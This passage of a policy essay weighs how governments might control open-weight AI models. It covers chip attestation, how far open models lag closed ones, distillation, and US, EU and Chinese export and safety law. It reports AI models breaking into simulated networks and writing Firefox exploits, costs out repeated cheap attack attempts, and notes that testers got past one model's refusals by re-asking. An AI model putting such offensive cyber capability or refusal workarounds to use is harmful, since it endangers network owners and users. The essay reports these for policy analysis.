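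Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions may make matters worse by moving people from auditable services to machines that nobody can audit. This is plausible, and it fits European customers' doubts about American closed models after June. His evidence is rather indirect, though. It includes a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That shows people ignore office rules, but it is a weak guide to how they would respond to a national ban. Khawam (2026) takes a middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that controls can still work after publication "but only at the right chokepoints". Large hosts are the obvious candidates, though they cannot be expected to stop a determined group with its own chips.

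### Rules built into the chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, would build controls into the hardware of private clusters. He thinks poorer countries need open-weight models because they can't train their own, so he would rather supervise the machines than restrict the weights.

His proposal relies on *attestation*, a way to prove what a chip is doing. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a statement about its software or workload, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing the user's data. One design, FlexHEG, would add a second processor in a tamper-proof case to enforce rules as well as report on compliance. The chip's owner or a group of governments could choose the rules.

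Gomes suggests starting with three:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models, judged by the computing that went into them, would run only as registered copies.
- Chips would report regularly to an overseer. A chip that missed its deadline would lose some of its abilities but would not shut down.

Machines without an internet connection could use a licence that the chip checks locally and the owner renews from time to time.

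The rule about training runs would probably miss the fine-tuning that removes a safeguard. Gomes makes the same criticism of European law, whose guidelines treat 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The fine-tuning that undid the filtering in Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took about one four-thousandth of that number. Gomes doesn't give a figure for his own threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that fine-tuning would also cover a huge number of students and small companies, and the chips would have to log all their training runs.

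A rule against unregistered copies is poorly suited to open-weight models. Moonshot's licence lets anybody copy K3, so the rule would take away part of what the licence grants. The chip would also have to recognise the model. It could compare the files with a list, but compressed and fine-tuned versions would not match. Gomes says his rules don't restrict how people deploy models, but this one seems to.

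The technology isn't ready for the largest models either. Most systems that can prove what software they are running use general-purpose processors. Gomes reports that these were on average about twelve times slower than AI chips in tests with DeepSeek's models. They can run small models, but people can run those on unsupervised computers anyway. Extending the protection to clusters of AI chips is the hard part, and Nvidia and the designers of FlexHEG are both working on it.

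Even if every new chip had these controls, existing chips would keep working without them. Gomes compares this with the Montreal Protocol, which allowed years of transition while new production met stricter limits, and argues that governments need to govern only the chips that enter the market from now on. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all the new chips were governed, ungoverned chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years.

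That is a small share, but there would still be nearly as many old chips as before, and someone who wants to run K3 needs only sixteen. Smugglers would supply some buyers. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up.

Chips wear out, unlike weights, so the stock of ungoverned chips would eventually disappear, much as the CFCs in old refrigerators leak away. But developers keep making smaller models more capable, so the old chips might still be good enough for dangerous work for most of their lives.

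Gomes thinks getting manufacturers to adopt the controls would be harder than designing them. The industry is more concentrated than CFC production was, so very few companies would have to agree. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. But customers may be less willing, because a government that can slow down a chip to stop an attack can also do it to punish a rival or silence a critic. Even allies might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Gomes would require several parties to sign any order to restrict a chip and would publish a log of all such orders. That should make abuse harder, but it would also make the controls slower to use in an emergency.

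### A cluster and a CFC plant

Like a CFC plant, a cluster has an owner, an address and an electricity bill, and inspectors can visit it. The comparison fits best for the huge clusters on which companies train their leading models. But two servers running K3 need about 20 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as three home car chargers, and fit in an ordinary equipment room, so they would be much harder to spot than a chemical plant.

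The bigger difference is that a computing cluster has many lawful uses, while a CFC plant had few left after the phase-out apart from making raw material for other chemicals. The same cluster can be used to forecast the weather, search for new drugs and run a banned model in a single day, without any change of equipment. Closing it would end the lawful uses too. Inspectors would have to examine the software, which the owner could delete before they arrived.

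If regulators missed a private cluster, air sampling could not reveal it later, the way it revealed unreported CFC-11. A cluster does give off heat, but the heat is the same whichever model it runs, so it can't be used to identify the model.

The hardware used for inference may be more like the refrigerators that contained CFCs than the plants that made them, because people owned refrigerators in too many places for governments to monitor. The comparison fits large hosts less well, since each serves many customers from a few sites and a government can contact it. The rest of the hardware is spread out much as refrigerators were, but its owners don't need refills from a supplier.

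## Who trains the next model and how fast others catch up

Someone has to train any model better than the published ones, so the cluster and team behind a new frontier model are the closest thing AI has to a CFC plant. The argument's fifth claim is that controlling them gains governments little, because open-weight models reach worrying capabilities soon after closed models do.

### If all frontier training stopped on one day

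Nobody has a plan that would get every developer in every country to stop training large new models tomorrow, but imagining such a halt helps show what it would and wouldn't do.

Every published model would stay available. Kimi K3 and its fine-tuned and compressed versions would run as they do now. Customers could also keep using closed models, since running a model doesn't involve training it, but the developers could still withdraw them.

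Many of these models would also keep improving. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai wrote in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "scaling post-training is all we did". Post-training is the shorter stage after pretraining, so the company had improved its model without pretraining a new one. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A halt on pretraining alone would not have stopped GLM-5.3, and one that also covered post-training would be harder to enforce because small training runs look like thousands of harmless ones.

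People could also write better software around existing models, for example to let a model plan a long task, use other programs and check its own work. As long as closed models stayed in service, anyone could use their answers to train an open-weight model. The best open-weight models would probably get closer to the best closed ones, which would barely be improving.

If all training stopped, the next generation of models would never be made. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with unusually strong defences and told several OpenAI models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was watching the network,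 some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, if all training had stopped after GPT-5.6 Sol, neither Astra model would exist for anyone to copy, and better software might not have brought Sol to the same level.

So the people who control frontier training control whether more capable models come to exist. The argument against the CFC comparison is right about the models already in circulation, but it goes too far if it implies that stopping the leaders would achieve nothing. But the halt in this example included everybody. If only the leading closed developers stopped, the companies behind them would keep training, and how long they took to catch up would matter a great deal.

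### How long the lag is

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. That date was, on average, four months earlier. An earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months.

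The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Every score is an estimate, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that was probably still worse could count as having caught up. When they instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

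How far Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 trailed closed models depends on whether you count the margin of error. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But the margin of error on its score ran from about 148 to 159, which overlaps with the scores of several later closed models.

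The distance in points gives another check. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the gap corresponds to

*8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months*

of progress, closer to the stricter figure than to the headline of four months. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. And closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which then can't set a record on anybody's index.

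A simpler method is to count the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model then scored 60.

For governments, a model's skill at breaking into computers matters more than its general score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. One part of the test had 70 short tasks, including some that a data analyst could do and others that normally need more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's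 V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

The other part was a long attack on a simulated corporate network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then. In its summary, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on this test.

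Newer results don't show the gap closing any further. In October 2026, Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI also reported a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
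|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | another general index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | cyber tasks, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | cyber tasks, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

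AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the last three rows don't show that the lag shrank in the summer and grew again in the autumn. But nearly all the estimates fall between three and ten months, and the recent cybersecurity estimates are around half a year. The fifth claim is fairly well supported if "soon" means within a year.

### What the lag leaves out

A model's lag on a benchmark can differ from its lag in the ability to do harm. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and there is no comparable estimate for biological weapons. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. But the best models were so near expert level that the test may have been too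 easy to reveal a difference that would matter in a laboratory, so the small gap doesn't show that the lag in biology was close to zero.

Abilities can also arrive suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on AISI's hardened network and Astra never did, but an average of many tests would have shown a much smaller difference between them. An open-weight model that is six months behind on average might take two years to reach a particular ability, or might reach it within weeks because its developer has learned that it is possible. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

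Some open-weight models are already good enough to be dangerous, however capable closed models become. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models, but GLM-5.2's successor could still produce the Firefox attacks. The existence of a better closed model does not protect people with unpatched browsers.

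Price can make up for some of the difference. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

*1 − 0.97⁷¹ ≈ 88%.*

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a skill will fail at the same step every time. But if a cheap model occasionally succeeds at a task, many attempts with it may be more useful than a single attempt with an expensive one.

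In November the testing company Vals found similarly low prices and a similarly modest performance gap, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cited an article in WIRED. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers could use. On the harder one, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of the 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

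A criminal may not be able to use the closed model at all, because OpenAI could refuse their requests or ban them. For them, the important date is when the first sufficiently capable open-weight model comes out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

### Copying from the leaders

Distillation is one way to stay close behind. Anthropic argued in July that the technique can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

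In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

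The dates limit how much this can explain about K3. Because of the June suspension, Moonshot had less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers before it launched K3, unless it had some other access. That could be enough for the final stages of training, where a thousand good examples can make a difference, but not for the whole model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and must have been well into pretraining before Fable 5 came out.

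Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because the companies it accuses sell cheaper alternatives to its products. But its claim about the mechanism is plausible, and if it is right, frontier developers influence the lag more than the argument against the CFC comparison implies. They can look for and close accounts that collect answers in bulk. They can also delay offering their best model to the public, which keeps its answers from competitors and everyone else. Neither works perfectly, since legitimate research use of a model can look much like an attempt to copy it.

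Followers learn from each other too. Chinese developers usually publish their models' designs along with the weights, so a discovery by one company saves work for the rest. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers built some of the largest American open releases of 2026 on Chinese models.

### Falling costs

Training also gets cheaper. Chips do more computing per dollar each year, and researchers find ways to reach the same result with less computing. If the two improvements are 1.5-fold and twofold in a year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls threefold. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost

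*$100 million ÷ 3³ ≈ $3.7 million*

after three years. Many universities and medium-sized companies could pay that, and so could some criminal organisations.

The future cost of a training run depends heavily on how fast costs fall, and nobody knows that rate well. After three years, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million if costs halve every year, but only $100,000 if they fall tenfold a year. These amounts cover only the computing for a single successful run. A newcomer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

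Estimates of training computation in Epoch AI's data show why the rate is hard to measure. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher on the index than the original GPT-4, from March 2023, with about a sixth of the computation. That is a reduction of about 2.8 times a year, and the true rate should be higher because DeepSeek's model was also better. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the estimated computation. Training can't have become 86 times more efficient in six months. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, so it may be wrong. It is also possible that xAI used its chips inefficiently, or that Moonshot learned a lot from other companies' models.

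*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs on a race of this kind. The access effect is that more people can afford any given capability over time. The performance effect is that the same improvements let the richest developers get more from their own budgets. A capability can therefore spread widely while the leaders stay ahead, and the leaders will usually be the first to discover dangerous capabilities.

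Falling training costs only partly explain why the present lag is so short. If costs fall threefold each year, a $100 million training run would still cost about $69 million four months later. A company that catches up that quickly must have a lot of money or a shortcut such as distillation. Cheaper training matters more for who can build models as capable as today's in 2029.

Because training gets cheaper every year, governments enforcing the imaginary halt would at first have to watch the few organisations that can afford $100 million, and after three years everyone who can afford a few million. The cost of building a CFC plant doesn't fall so quickly. Training efficiency would probably improve more slowly if the leading laboratories closed, since they make many of the discoveries, but chip designers would presumably keep working. Governments could therefore maintain a halt on frontier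 training for a while with much less effort than for decades.

### Chips as a limit on training

Since training needs so many chips, a government can slow down foreign developers by blocking chip sales to them. Anthropic has long supported such controls on China. In its July statement, it argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States does, and that chip controls also hinder developers whom American law can't reach directly. For example, the US government can't order Moonshot to keep the weights of its next model private, but it can influence how many chips Moonshot can get to train it.

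China seems to be short of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the largest Chinese training runs have used around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 25 times that.

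Chinese models are only months behind, though their developers have so much less computing power that one might expect a lag of several years. Withers (2024) reasonably predicted in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag. It has since grown from three months to four on Epoch AI's index but shortened on AISI's cyber tests.

This doesn't prove that chip controls have failed, because without them Chinese developers might have caught up completely, or overtaken the American ones and published the results. Just Security is more sceptical, arguing that controls can delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads, because so many people around the world now improve and adapt published models. Both views are consistent with controls having lengthened the lag to a few months.

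Restricting chip exports is a reasonable way to try to delay the next open-weight model, but it won't stop people from using one that has already been released, because running it takes only a handful of chips.

For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer American lead how long that lead would need to be before the United States could safely slow down. None of them had a clear answer.

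### Few companies publish the leading open-weight models

Somebody has to train each open-weight model, and few companies can train one near the frontier. Much of the worry about these models overlooks this and treats them as something nobody controls. In 2026 the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data came mostly from Moonshot and Z.ai, with DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters since mid-2024, and they came from three companies.

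The number of models available for download makes the field look more crowded than it is. The Manhattan Institute reports that Hugging Face has more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, but most of the people who made them could not have trained Qwen itself. If Alibaba stopped publishing, they could keep fine-tuning the versions they have, but to get a better base model they would have to switch to another company's.

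The lag would also look longer without the Chinese companies. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and on Epoch AI's index it scored slightly below o1, a closed model from December 2024, so it was at least seven months behind. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scored above o1 and only slightly below o3, which was then three months old. The margins of error are wide, but the order is probably right. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them, and that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

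Companies that release open weights can also stop. Meta became known for open weights with Llama, but in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only as a service. Alibaba has done the same with some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, while continuing to publish others. A developer that releases its weights lets competitors sell access to its model, which becomes harder to justify as training gets more expensive.

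So far the Chinese releases have continued. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people have been predicting a clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, and his next point was about security and control. Some observers took the call for openness as settling the question, but Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

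Three months later, the Chinese government proposed adding advanced AI to its list of controlled exports. The draft of 16 October would require a licence to export the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 exceeds that threshold, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed the threshold too. The rule could therefore cover most of the companies that now keep the lag short.

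It might not stop them, because technology that is already public would be exempt and the government has promised easier procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's policy. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. Her reading fits the promise of automatic licences better, since a government can stop granting them whenever it likes.

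In the short run, the proposal may even speed up publication. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release large models before the rules take effect, because models that are already public are exempt. The Montreal Protocol's late baseline for developing countries gave them a similar incentive to increase CFC use before the baseline was set.

If every leading open-weight developer stopped publishing, their existing models would remain available, but the lag behind closed models would grow by about a month every month for as long as closed models kept improving. Governments would then have a lasting advantage, contrary to the fifth claim. But at least every developer of strong models would have to stop, because the lag depends on the best open-weight model available. One developer that kept publishing could supply the whole world with a single upload, whereas a CFC producer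 that ignored the rules could supply only as many customers as its factory had the capacity to serve.

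## Laws and proposals that act on the decision to publish weights

A government's best chance to control an open-weight model is before anyone publishes the weights. But neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission to publish, and China has only proposed a licence. Their existing powers come mostly from export and product-safety law, which lawmakers designed for physical goods.

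### American export rules and published files

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, don't cover technology or software that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting a file on a public website counts. The exclusion makes sense for most technical information, since there is little point in licensing the export of something a foreigner can read in a library. With weights, the odd result is that a company may need a licence to send a controlled model to one customer in Singapore but may not need one to upload the same model for the whole world.

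The Biden administration kept this gap when it wrote the first controls on weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and did not cover open-source AI, as Just Security pointed out. The rule never affected closed models either. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, and Commerce formally rescinded it in a November 2026 rule about foreign access to chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

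Commerce issued its June order against Anthropic as an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied on a power in a 2018 law to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) asks what counts as an export when a model stays on American servers and foreigners only send it questions.

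Weights are an easier case, because a foreigner who downloads them receives the model itself. If Commerce learned that an American company was about to publish a dangerous model, it could probably send a similar letter before the upload. After that, the exclusion for published software would be an obstacle, and there would be little left to control. Such an order therefore depends on officials hearing about the release beforehand.

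Officials may well hear about advanced models before their release. Ten days before the letter, the president signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government before releasing such models. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) says the arrangement is backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply in June. Two weeks later, another developer previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners.

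The arrangement is fast, but it gives developers little guidance. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the June order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A developer that plans to publish weights needs to know, while it is still choosing its training data, which abilities would lead to a refusal, because it can exclude them most effectively at that stage.

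### American responses to Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, some administration officials suggested that they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to MacCarthy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this as an argument about trade, and the idea seems to have more to do with protecting American companies than with what the models can do.

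Export controls are poorly suited to Chinese weights because they govern what leaves the United States, not what enters it. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed foreign companies. The listing may have made training harder, but Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the following year. Stopping Americans from using those models would take a separate ban on downloading or hosting them.

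The National Law Review warns that American companies may still break export rules by how they use Chinese models. For example, an engineer who pastes export-controlled designs into a service hosted in China may be exporting them. The engineer could avoid sending anything abroad by running the downloaded model on the company's own machine.

The technology industry campaigned against restrictions. Its July letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights protect customers from depending on a single supplier, but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but objects to also exempting them from safety requirements. He is right to object, because competition and privacy are good reasons to allow most open models, but not to publish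 one that could help somebody make a pathogen.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September, is much milder than a ban. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards but describes its contents similarly. It adds that the government would have to make regular announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries. Such warnings might influence a bank's choice of model, but they would not stop anyone from publishing or downloading one.

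### Bills aimed at American developers

Two other drafts in Congress would regulate developers before they release a model. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish a safety plan, hire independent auditors every six months and disclose the results of their risk assessments before each release. The plan would have to cover catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes such as a cyberattack. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

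This would give the public much better information about a model before its weights came out. But a company that disclosed an alarming result would apparently still be free to publish the weights. The federal testing centre's standards would be voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The revenue threshold also works poorly for open weights, because a well-funded start-up can train a strong model and release it before earning much money.

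*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators' September draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The House draft seems to lack that blocking power. Both drafts would also override some state AI laws, so if Congress passed a weak version, states might be unable to add a stronger check of their own.

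### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before speaking. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be such a rule if weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

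The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption software. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the court never settled the question.

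The comparison only partly fits, because the panel relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads a list of a trillion numbers that way. But researchers do study weights, and a developer could reasonably claim that it shares its results by publishing them. A court might also accept that weights are partly speech and still allow the government to regulate what they do when someone runs them.

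Vagle's advice to build in the protections anyway is sensible, because it would let a law survive either answer. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censors in Maryland. It required the censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. For weights, this might mean giving an agency a fixed number of days to test a model, after which it must persuade a judge to block publication. The unpublished letter of June would do badly by that standard. A short deadline would be hard on the testers, who may need weeks to find out what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model.

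Banning foreign models would also raise a First Amendment problem. Moonshot has no First Amendment right to publish from Beijing, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. An American who wanted to download K3 could cite that decision to challenge a ban. The government would presumably reply that model weights, unlike pamphlets, can be used to break into computer networks.

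### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence, along with information about the model's design and use, doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

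The exemption disappears when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whether its weights are public or not. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb it would reach the threshold after

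*10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,*

or 16 trillion. Developers have trained several recent models on more text than that, so K3 is probably near the line or over it.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, good documentation and warnings for people who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor such a model after release.

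The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are serious for a company that keeps its weights private, but they would have less effect on K3. An order could make Moonshot close its European service and remove its official download page, but the Commission would need other legal grounds to act against independent hosts, and nobody could collect the private copies. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, but a user who returns a file of weights may well keep a copy.

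The Commission would do better to act before release, and the Act lets it do so. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be well before training ends. Officials could then ask for test results and press the developer to keep the weights private. But the developer does not have to wait for approval, and a company with little business in Europe has little to lose by ignoring the Commission.

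The law also doesn't cover most people who modify a model after its release. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost around $11 million at the price Maiwald and colleagues' figures imply. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so someone who does it would usually not count as a new provider.

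### China's proposed licence

Xi Jinping's July speech called for openness, but also for "security and controllability" and better measures against loss of control. Webster points out that the Chinese phrase it used for open source and openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, so repeating it was hardly a new promise to publish every model's weights. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

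The draft export controls that followed in October come closer to a licence for publishing weights than anything else in the three jurisdictions. They were still a proposal in early December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, on 16 October. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that licensing weights to someone abroad triggers registration, and that registering is not the same as applying for permission.

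It is less clear whether a free upload to a public website triggers the registration duty. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the scope of the duty unsettled.

Under the draft, a frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of these tests:

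- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance, safety or how much people use it

According to ChinaTalk, no published Chinese model has reached the first threshold. The second matters more, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The third is so vague that it could cover a small but popular model, and it would also cover most models built to stay below the other two.

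Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a ministry spokesperson described the automatic licences promised for open-source releases as immediate. However, no procedure for technology exists yet, and automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. Colville expects the ministry to use the licences mainly for monitoring, so it would learn of each release in advance. American officials receive no comparable routine notice before a company uploads a model.

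The draft also lists technologies that nobody could export, even with a licence. They include AI for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure and evade defences, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data. The ban on attack tools is the part closest to a safety rule. It could matter a great deal if officials applied it to general-purpose models that are good at hacking, but its wording seems aimed at more specialised tools.

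Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a program that makes models run more efficiently. Colville thinks the program might have needed a licence under the new rules. DeepSeek may have planned the release date long before the announcement, but the exemption for technology that is already public would now cover the program.

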